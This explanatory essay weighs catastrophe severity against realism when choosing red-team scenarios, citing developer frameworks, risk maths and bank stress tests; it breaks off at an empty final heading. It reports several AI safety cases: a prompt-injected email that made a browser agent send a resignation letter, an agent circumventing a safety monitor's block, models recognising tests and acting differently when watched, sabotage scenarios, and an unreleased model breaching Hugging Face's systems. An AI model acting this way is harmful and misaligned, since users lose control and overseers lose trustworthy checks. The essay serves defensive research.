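# Severity and realism in choosing imagined failures for AI training

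## What is being traded, and how to count it

Companies that build AI systems try to find failures before users encounter them. A red team (people or programs whose job is to make the system fail) invents scenarios, which are situations in which the system might do harm. A program that produces scenarios automatically is called a generator. Some scenarios describe catastrophes that may never happen, such as a model sabotaging the safety research it is supposed to help with. Others describe small errors that happen daily, such as an assistant claiming to have run a check it never ran. Staff time and computing power are limited, so more work on one kind means less on the other. The right split depends on how bad each failure would be, how often it would happen, and whether practice in invented situations changes what the system does in deployment, when people actually use it.

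### From an invented attack to a training example

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. Such an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to invent these attacks. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would react, and the attacking model revises the draft before finalizing it. One of the resulting attacks was an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

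OpenAI found this in its own tests, then used the attack to strengthen the agent. This method, called adversarial training, trains a system on inputs chosen because it fails on them. It usually runs as a loop, because a system that has learned to resist old attacks needs new ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger version in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. The attacker earns reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn it for resisting and still finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to write training attacks for its GPT-5.6 model.

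A failure can also be used as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for its September 2026 model, the company checked that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) from earlier rounds no longer worked. A scenario used in training is a weaker test afterwards, because the model may have learned little beyond that one answer.

### Severity, and what "realistic" means

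Severity is how much harm the system's failure would cause in the scenario. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. This kind of scale ranks failures but doesn't show how many false reports of success are as severe as one deletion. Trading one against the other requires a common unit, such as money or injuries.

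Severity should also count only the harm the failure adds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red teams with those in computer security, repeats the criticism that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in attack success without asking whether a web search would have turned up the same material.

"Realism" is harder to define, because people use the word for three properties, and a scenario can have some without the others. Likelihood is how often the scenario, or something close to it, would occur in real use. Feasibility is whether the scenario could occur at all and whether it leaves the system a right action to take. Resemblance is how hard it is for a person or the model under test to tell the scenario from real use.

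The resignation email has resemblance, since the inbox and the request are ordinary. It is also feasible, because the agent can ignore the email and write the reply. Its likelihood is probably very low, as few attackers would gain anything from it. By contrast, a request to fix a failing test is among the most common a coding agent receives, but the scenario has likelihood without resemblance if the simulated computer returns obviously fake output.

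A designer who keeps adding difficulties to a task can easily make it infeasible. OpenAI gave its agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but made sure each could be completed safely. Otherwise, the agent could learn only to give up or to choose among wrong actions.

Resemblance matters because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) treat this as a capability, separate from any tendency to act on it. They showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Li and colleagues point out that recognition can distort a result in either direction, since a model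 may behave well because it is being observed or badly because it judges that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six models in the study, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found a way to separate the effect of the task from that of its surroundings. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they built a close imitation of the coding tool Claude Code and ran two kinds of task in it. When the tasks came from the institute's own everyday use, models could barely tell the simulation from real use; the best was right 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the tasks offered a chance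 to sabotage safety research, every model they tested rated the simulation as more test-like than real use. The surroundings were equally convincing in both cases, so the unusual task is the most likely giveaway. A scenario's low likelihood therefore reduces its resemblance to real use, and Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for severe scenarios.

### Expected loss, and the number nobody has observed

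The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them.

Suppose a system carries out 10 million tasks a day. Failure A has a probability of 1 in 10 million per task and costs 1,000,000. Failure B has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and costs 1. The expected daily loss is tasks × probability × cost:

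- A: 10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000
- B: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1 = 10,000

A looks a hundred times worse than B. But if A's probability is really 1 in a billion, its expected loss falls to 10,000 a day, the same as B's. If A is rarer still, B has the higher expected loss.

So the ranking depends on the probability of A, which nobody has measured before release. A test of 100,000 tasks would find about 100 cases of B, but would have only a 1% chance of finding A even once at the higher probability, and a 0.01% chance at the lower. To conclude with 95% confidence that A is rarer than 1 in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million consecutive tasks without it, or a shortcut such as importance sampling, which draws samples where the failure is common and then corrects for that bias. Release would settle the question within days, but each observed case of A would do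 1,000,000 units of harm.

What developers often have instead is an argument. The agent lacks the permissions, say, and a second check would catch the error, so the probability must be around 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. It is the probability of the disaster *given that the argument is sound*. Write X for the disaster and S for a sound argument, and the full probability is

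$$P(X) = P(X \mid S)\,P(S) + P(X \mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S).$$

In their example, an argument yields a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total chance is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the original figure. The assumed flaw rate is at the low end of an estimate they cite, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get.

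The thousandfold jump doesn't apply directly to failure A, because A's probability is per task and testing limits how wrong the argument can be. If A happened once in 1,000 tasks, the 100,000 tests would have shown it many times. A clean run puts A's probability below about 3 in 100,000, provided the tests cover the conditions in which A arises. If that ceiling replaces the second 1 in 1,000, A's probability could still be about 3 in 100 million. The expected loss would then be roughly 310,000 a day, or 31 times that of B, although the argument taken at face value made the two equal. A second, independent argument would help, since both would have to fail.

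### Three rules for weighing cases

Minimising expected loss puts A first at a probability of 1 in 10 million and gives no preference at 1 in a billion. The method's strength is that it uses all the available information, but this is also a weakness when some of that information is a guess.

A developer can instead minimise the worst case, the largest loss that any scenario could cause. Under this rule, A comes first at any probability above zero, and B gets attention only once A is impossible. This makes sense against an attacker, who looks for the failure, so its frequency in ordinary traffic hardly matters. OpenAI scores GPT-6 Astra this way against attackers that adapt over a conversation. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* allowed attempts.

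When no attacker is choosing the input, the rule has a problem because somebody can always imagine a larger harm. In the general version of this worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a big enough claimed disaster outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be right about AI as a whole, but the probability of a single invented scenario might still be 1 in a billion. Bank regulators deal with this by searching for the worst case only among sufficiently plausible scenarios.

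Conditional value at risk is a compromise between the two rules. It is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, where the developer picks α, often a few percent. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for it, which in terms of a loss L reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

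The best η is the threshold at which the tail begins. For the worst 5% of tasks in the example, η is zero because far fewer than 5% of tasks lose anything. The result is then the average loss across all tasks divided by 0.05. The table shows how much each failure contributes under each rule.

| Rule | A at 1 in 10 million | A at 1 in a billion | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
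| Worst single task | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5% of tasks | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average over the worst 0.01% of tasks | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5% of days | about 3,500,000 | about 200,000 | about 10,000 |

Over the worst 5% of tasks, the compromise ranks A and B exactly as expected loss does, because the two failures together affect only about 0.1% of tasks and so both fall entirely inside the tail. B starts to drop out only when α falls below about 0.1%. Counting by days gives a different answer. At 1 in a billion, A happens on about one day in a hundred, which puts it in the worst 5% of days, while B causes about the same loss every day. Anyone who adopts this rule therefore has to specify whether the 5% refers to tasks, days or some other unit.

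Liu and colleagues apply it to the worst share of a model's responses to each prompt. They object to plain averages because many very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones. A small α concentrates training on extreme failures but can make the model needlessly cautious. They doubt that one value suits every use, so they train a single model whose α the user can adjust. Any such method is limited against failure A, because training estimates the tail from a batch of sampled responses. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million will almost never be in the batch, so somebody first has to invent a scenario in which it is common.

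### Why the worst harm may not be the best training data

All of these rules rank harms. A developer choosing training data needs to rank scenarios by how much loss training on them would prevent, and that order can be quite different. If A's rate is 1 in 10 million, training that makes A 1% rarer in real use prevents a loss of 10,000 a day, as much as eliminating B entirely. If the improvement appears only in the simulator, it prevents no loss. If the training also makes the system refuse 1 harmless task in 100, at a loss of 0.2 each, those refusals add a loss of 20,000 a day, and the developer would have done better to leave A alone.

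The training has to change behaviour. A system learns little from a scenario it already handles, so OpenAI prioritises attacks that currently succeed against its agent. The effect can be large. OpenAI reports that one class of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red, in which the attacker's text is disguised as the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. A change can also be shallower than it looks. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that opens every reply with a refusal appears perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but may not have learned to correct itself after starting an unsafe answer.

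The change also has to carry over to situations outside training. OpenAI checks this by keeping some attacking models out of training and by building some tests after training ends. In one of the later tests, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is decent evidence that the lesson reaches unfamiliar tests, but weaker evidence about deployment, because models can often tell tests from deployment. There is more direct evidence that attacks carry over. GPT-Red developed its attacks against a simulated vending-machine agent, then used them on the live machine in OpenAI's office and, according to OpenAI, achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. The weakness found in simulation was therefore real, but this result doesn't show whether a fix learned in simulation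 would hold up as well.

Finally, the loss in ordinary performance must not outweigh the gains from training. *CHASE* (2026) reports that adversarial training gave a model broader resistance to attacks, but that the model then complied with only 24% of harmless prompts containing figurative language. It also refused most harmless prompts framed as games or stories, while still answering more than 60% of the factual ones. The paper defends this as a reasonable trade-off because attackers favour those framings, though a novelist using the model would disagree. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, it found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals on its tests. This may be partly because OpenAI rewarded the defending models for finishing the original task, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

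## How AI developers and red teams choose which harms to test

Large AI developers publish rules for choosing which catastrophes to prepare for. The rules set a high bar for severity and a low one for likelihood. Usually it is enough that somebody can describe how the harm would happen.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles smaller harms elsewhere, and set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It routinely tests new models for a dangerous capability if the risk meets five criteria:

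- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the threshold above.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

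OpenAI's main list of harms covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. It keeps five more on a secondary list for further study, including nuclear weapons and models that undermine their own safeguards.

None of the five criteria concerns likelihood. The first is a fairly weak test of feasibility, since a causal chain can be possible at every step and still almost never happen. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release. It also uses severity to direct effort within an area, giving biological tests priority over chemical ones because a biological attack could do more damage.

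The criteria can also exclude a harm that many people consider both severe and likely. The first version of the framework, from 2023, covered persuasion, and its top level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society must help resist manipulation but says this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. That seems right, at least for choosing tests, because being slow or hard to measure in advance doesn't make a harm smaller.

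OpenAI later brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. This document covers manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework still leaves out, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It also sets a far lower severity bar, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. When OpenAI (2026) published this second document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

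The European rules behind the second list are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They may give the estimates as numbers, words such as "moderate", or a position on a likelihood-by-severity grid. OpenAI reports that it estimates both for three of its four risks, and that its methods for the fourth, manipulation, are at an early stage. It thinks monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release.

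OpenAI publishes a set of tiers that describe capabilities. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Turning a tier into a probability of harm would require knowing how many such people would try, how many the safeguards would stop, and how many of the rest would succeed. OpenAI deals with some of the uncertainty by being cautious, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

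The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, without giving a casualty figure. It names four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the automation of research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the catastrophe will not follow. The argument about sabotage can be fairly simple while the risk is only plausible, but must become more thorough as the risk gets harder to rule out. This is a sensible way to account for likelihood without a numerical estimate, although it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever evaluates the argument.

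Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company describes a path to severe harm, then works out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in it. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. The two companies were assessing similar technology, so they probably disagreed because they use different rules to select harms.

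### Harms that have never happened

All of these frameworks address harms nobody has observed, despite the obvious objection that this effort could go to the ordinary failures piling up in the logs. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past frequency, and waiting for data on it would mean waiting for it to happen. OpenAI argues in a footnote that experience from past releases is informative about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may call for substantial safeguards before the first case. The top tier of its framework, Critical, is for new kinds of threat that lack a ready precedent.

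A record without catastrophes, like a short test run without failures, is weak evidence of safety. Three years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year, and even that assumes the rate stayed constant while the models became more capable.

In cybersecurity, a hypothetical threshold quickly became a practical one. In April 2025, no OpenAI model had reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a coming model, Astra, might have reached it, and it confirmed this in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model in September. Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. A developer who relied on past cases in April 2025 would have put the threat's frequency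 at zero, and that estimate would have been wrong within about 17 months.

In the meantime, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, internal use of its strongest models and their largest training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI doesn't say whether this gap contributed to the breach, but it has since widened the monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run.

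Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework because its models are reaching thresholds that were once hypothetical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still uses the same three areas.

The reply is a good reason not to demand a track record before preparing for a harm, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two unprecedented harms. A generator can write thousands of plausible stories, so OpenAI's remaining criteria rule out most of the candidates. That is one reason it matters that some of those criteria have little to do with how much harm to expect.

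### The case for realistic attackers

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming research as a whole has worked on the wrong problems. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers. They want red teams to start from a particular product's safety specification, which states what the product should and shouldn't do, and to give it priority over abstract ethical principles.

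Which harms to test depends on the product, partly because the same output can be fine in one product and a failure in another. A brainstorming tool for novelists may reasonably produce a violent scene that a children's maths tutor should refuse, so a test that either fails or allows every violent reply will misjudge one of them. A product can also do things its underlying model can't. For example, an agent may safely create a sensitive image and save it, then cause harm by emailing it to the wrong person. A red team that tests the model without its email tool will miss this failure.

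Their other main demand is realistic threat models. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what access and computing power the attacker has, and how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody notices. Answering these questions realistically changes which attacks deserve attention.

Much research on chatbots looks for a single message that gets a forbidden answer. Wang and colleagues would test long conversations first, because models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a long conversation, and because input and output filters catch single messages more easily. The choice of tests also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who goes through a company's own service can't try unlimited prompts, since the company may ban the account or fix the weakness. An attacker who has the model's internal parameters hardly needs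 a clever prompt, because brief extra training is generally enough to break the safeguards. Wang and colleagues also want voice assistants tested with accents, interruptions and background noise, much of which synthetic speech leaves out.

This argument is mostly about how likely the attack is. It doesn't imply that red teams should prefer common harms to catastrophic ones, and Wang and colleagues list biological weapons among the misuses that red teams test for. A developer can choose to test for a catastrophe because it is severe and still insist on a realistic attacker. Anthropic does this in its threshold for new biological weapons, where the imagined team has, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. Anthropic chose that sort of team because it would be realistic.

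Both approaches have limits. A specification contains only the failures its writers thought of, so a red team that keeps to it will miss the rest. Questions about an attacker's motive and budget are little use when the danger is the model's own behaviour, as in Anthropic's sabotage threshold, because there may be no attacker.

Realism also costs money. Testing an agent properly can require synthetic websites, virtual machines and simulated network traffic, and Wang and colleagues expect many researchers to settle for oversimplified threats. They ask red teams whose simulated internet is too simple to report how much the simplification might distort their results. The request seems modest, and it would help readers compare a frightening result from a crude simulation with a mild one from a good simulation.

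### How practitioners choose

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful behaviour. The scenarios depended a lot on who chose them. Practitioners' academic backgrounds shaped whether they saw the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Some started from jailbreaks they had seen people use, others from a gap in existing methods or regulation.

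They also got their material in different ways, by writing new prompts, adapting existing datasets, or drawing on people's interactions with models. Adapting a dataset saves work, but it also means adopting the dataset's definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare several widely used datasets and find quite different definitions. In AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings from 2023, harm means breaking the model's safety constraints. HarmBench, from 2024, uses a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. Neither definition separates common harms from rare ones, so a success rate on such a dataset weights each harm by how many prompts the dataset happens to include about it.

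According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Drawing on earlier research, they also argue that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulatory compliance or publicly controversial. They trace part of this to red teaming's military origins, which make people more likely to picture a threat as an enemy. Many everyday harms can occur without an attacker. In one earlier experiment they cite, language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English.

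Twenty-two interviews can show how people choose which harms to test, but not how common each approach is. Still, the preference for measurable risks fits the developers' own documents. OpenAI makes measurability a formal requirement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy and robotics, but the company tests only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess. Its other, better reason is that faster AI research could bring all the other dangers forward. Some of this preference is unavoidable because teams can't run tests they don't know how to build, but reading the resulting list of tests as a ranking of harms would be a mistake.

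### The likelihood-by-severity grid

Organisations that want an explicit ranking often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high, so nobody has to supply an exact number. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that this can produce a ranking worse than chance when severe risks also tend to be rare.

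Take a grid with two rows and two columns. A failure counts as likely if its probability this year is above 50%, and as severe if it would cost more than $500,000. Failures that are both get high priority, failures that are one or the other get medium, and the rest get low. Now consider three failures:

| Failure | Probability | Cost | Grid priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
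| In between | 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| Rare and severe | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |

The failure with the lowest priority has four times the expected loss of either of the others. The same problem affects any failures whose probability and cost in millions of dollars add up to 0.75, as they do for these three. The grid gives low priority to such failures in the middle of the range, where expected loss is above $125,000, and medium priority to those at the two ends, where it is below. Whenever the grid ranks one of these failures above another, the order is wrong, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

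The result depends on how severity and frequency are related. If the severe failures were also the frequent ones, the same grid would work reasonably well. But developers choosing between rare, severe failures and frequent, mild ones face something close to Cox's bad case. The result also assumes that expected loss is the right standard. Someone who wanted to minimise the worst case would agree with ranking the rare, severe failure above the intermediate one, but not with ranking the frequent, mild failure above it.

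A better design divides probability and cost into bands that each cover a factor of ten, numbers the bands in order, and adds the two band numbers. Adding them is roughly equivalent to multiplying probability by cost to get expected loss. The remaining errors come from rounding, but they can still be large. Suppose one failure has a probability of 0.9% and costs $90,000, for an expected loss of $810. Another has a probability of 1.1% and costs $11,000, for an expected loss of $121. Both costs fall in the band from $10,000 to $100,000, but the second probability is just over the 1% line. The second failure therefore scores a point higher, even though its expected loss is less than a sixth of the first's.

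Choosing different bands doesn't help when nobody knows a failure's probability. A coarse grid would label both 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion "rare", though the difference can decide which failure matters more, as in the earlier example of failures A and B. A team that has to use a grid could mark a range of cells for each catastrophe. If the range runs from low to high priority, the team knows it needs a better estimate.

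### Software flaws: severity against exploitation

In computer security, defenders can observe which flaws attackers use. AI developers mostly lack this kind of evidence. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains both.

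FIRST compared severity and likelihood of attack as rules for deciding which software flaws to repair. It used data on about 139,000 published flaws, of which attackers tried to exploit about 3,900, or 2.8%, in October 2023.

| Repair rule | Share of all flaws repaired | Share of exploited flaws repaired | Share of repairs that fixed an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
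| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

Ranking flaws by severity required about 25 repairs for every exploited flaw fixed, compared with about 1.5 when ranking by predicted exploitation. Predicted exploitation is therefore the better starting point for an organisation that can repair only a small share of its flaws each month.

The EPSS rule also missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. The severity rule caught about 700 more of them but required some 76,000 extra repairs, or roughly 100 for each additional catch. Whether those repairs are worthwhile depends on what the missed flaws would have let an attacker do. If one of them could shut down a hospital, 100 repairs might be justified. Because EPSS measures how probable an attack is and not how much damage it would do, using the two scores together makes more sense than choosing between them.

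EPSS is trained on past attacks and covers only published flaws, so a flaw that nobody has disclosed has no score. Its estimates could also fall behind if attacks become much easier. A model such as Astra, which according to OpenAI can develop new exploits largely by itself, might make it worth targeting flaws that attackers had previously ignored, and the scores would reflect this only after the attacks had begun.

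## Bank stress tests: the worst case within a limit on plausibility

Banks face a similar choice with much better data. In a stress test, a bank or its supervisor imagines a bad economy, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimates how much the bank would lose. Supervisors can use this estimate to decide how much capital the bank must hold against losses.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, required in 2005 that stress-test scenarios be plausible and severe, and that they suggest ways to reduce the risk. The first two requirements conflict, because worse recessions are usually less likely. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) turned all three requirements into a calculation. They thought that people who pick scenarios by hand include some so implausible that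 managers don't know whether to act on the results, and miss plausible ones because nothing similar has happened yet.

The method limits how implausible a scenario can be, then searches all scenarios within that limit for the one with the largest loss. The goal is still to minimise the worst-case loss, but extremely improbable disasters can't dominate the analysis.

### Measuring plausibility

A scenario here is a list of values for risk factors such as economic growth, interest rates and exchange rates. Past data give each factor's average, how much it varies, and how the factors move together. The Mahalanobis distance combines these into one number. It is roughly how many standard deviations the scenario lies from the average, after allowing for correlations:

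$$d(r)=\sqrt{(r-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)}$$

Here *r* is the scenario, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the factors' variances and covariances. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario.

Take house prices in two neighbouring countries, *x* and *y*, each standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

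$$d=\sqrt{\frac{x^2-2\rho xy+y^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8:

- Both fall by 3: √((9 − 14.4 + 9) / 0.36) = √10, or about 3.2.
- One falls by 3 and the other rises by 3: √((9 + 14.4 + 9) / 0.36) = √90, or about 9.5.

Each price moves equally far in both scenarios, but in the second, the prices move against their usual relationship. If the prices follow a normal distribution, outcomes close to the first scenario are more than 10¹⁷ times as likely as outcomes close to the second.

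### Searching for the largest loss

The worst scenario within the limit depends on the bank. Suppose the limit is √10 and a bank that lends in both countries loses 1 for each standard deviation that either price falls. Its worst case is that both prices fall by 3 standard deviations, for a loss of 6. A second bank has bet that prices in the first country will do better than prices in the second. It loses nothing if both fall by 3. Its worst case within the same limit is a fall of 1 in the first country and a rise of 1 in the second, for a loss of 2.

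Breuer and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a simulated portfolio of 100 loans worth €10,000 each. In one version the customers borrowed in euros, and in the other in Swiss francs. The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42. The table compares it with the worst scenario at the same distance, for the riskier of two groups of borrowers.

| Loans | Average conditions | GDP falls 3% | Worst case, equally plausible |
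|---|---|---|---|
| In euros | €16,000 profit | €14,249 profit | €13,291 profit |
| In Swiss francs | €16,001 profit | €15,950 profit | €98,101 loss |

The recession barely affects the franc loans, so a bank that tested only for recession would think them very safe. The danger is a rise in the franc, which increases what customers owe in euros and makes more of them default. The loss of €98,101 is more than the roughly €80,000 of capital regulators would require for the portfolio.

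The search also meets the third requirement, because it identifies the factor responsible. For the franc loans, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65% to 100% of the worst-case loss, depending on the limit and the borrowers. The bank could therefore buy currency options to offset most of the expected loss, although they would protect it imperfectly if interest rates changed too.

Breuer and colleagues say their method ensures that no harmful scenario is missed, but this holds only within the chosen limit. For the safer group of franc borrowers, the worst case was still a profit of €13,859 at a distance of 4, but a loss of €135,203 at 6. The worst case at 4 was a weaker franc, which reduces the euro value of the bank's interest margin, while at 6 it was a stronger franc. A bank that stopped at 4 would have prepared for the wrong event, and the mathematics doesn't determine where to set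 the limit.

### Counting factors and filling in the rest

Earlier researchers set the limit by probability, for example by searching the region that contains 95% of outcomes. With this method, the worst case they find depends on how many factors the analyst lists. Breuer and colleagues describe a case in which two risk managers study the same bond portfolio. One uses 150 factors to describe interest rates and the other uses 310, and the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high.

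Every extra factor moves a typical outcome farther from the center of the distribution, so the region has to grow to keep holding 95% of outcomes. With normally distributed factors, it extends to a distance of about 13.4 for 150 factors and 18.8 for 310. The search can then use all the extra distance on whichever factor hurts the bank most. Breuer's *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* shows that this happens even when the added factors have no effect on the portfolio. Fixing the distance instead of the probability solves the problem.

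A second result concerns the factors that a scenario leaves out. Suppose an analyst decides that house prices in the first country fall by 3 and has no view about the second. There are several ways to fill the gap:

| Prices in the second country | Distance | Loss to the bank that lends in both |
|---|---|---|
| Their expected value given the fall in the first (−2.4) | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Their long-run average (0) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
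| Their last observed value, if that was +1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Breuer and colleagues prove that the first option gives the most plausible scenario if the factors' joint distribution belongs to a broad family that includes the normal distribution. Simulating the whole range of likely values for the missing factors is equally plausible but takes more computing. Keeping the other factors at their normal values makes the scenario here both less plausible and less severe.

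### Where the measure can fail

Correlations measured in calm periods can be badly wrong in a crisis. Suppose house prices in the two countries are uncorrelated in ordinary years but have a correlation of 0.8 in a crash. If prices are normally distributed, the chance that the first bank loses at least 6 is about 1 in 90,000 using the calm-period correlation, but about 1 in 1,300 using the crash correlation. A bank relying on the calm-period data could exclude the scenario it most needs to consider.

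One response is to treat the correlations as uncertain too. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) searches for the most damaging correlations within a separate Mahalanobis limit. This helps, but the analyst still has to estimate how much correlations vary, probably from the same history. *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) instead measures the distance between whole covariance matrices. It also notes that describing the same portfolio with different factors would require an entirely different correlation test, and doubts that a universal measure of plausibility could exist for such tests.

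Fat tails, meaning that extreme events happen more often than a normal distribution predicts, cause a different problem. Breuer and colleagues allow some fat-tailed distributions, and the ranking of scenarios by distance still holds for these. But the choice of distribution changes how likely a given distance is, and therefore how cautious a limit on distance is. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a fall in GDP at least as large as theirs, 5.42 standard deviations, is about 1 in 30 million. Under a common fat-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom), it is about 1 in 1,300.

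Researchers are still working on how to construct plausible scenarios with losses more severe than any on record. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) starts from the observation that, when losses are very large, the risk factors tend to cluster around a few most likely combinations. The method estimates these combinations and extrapolates to more severe losses. It worked in numerical experiments on two models of financial networks. This is encouraging, but the experiments are a much easier test than a real crisis.

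The hardest objection is that a search over distances can miss some events with no precedent. It can find a combination of interest rates and exchange rates that has never occurred, which reduces the bias towards history, but it can't find a danger that works through a factor missing from its list. If a cyberattack stopped a bank from processing payments, a model of GDP, interest rates and exchange rates would miss most of the damage.

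### Starting from the failure

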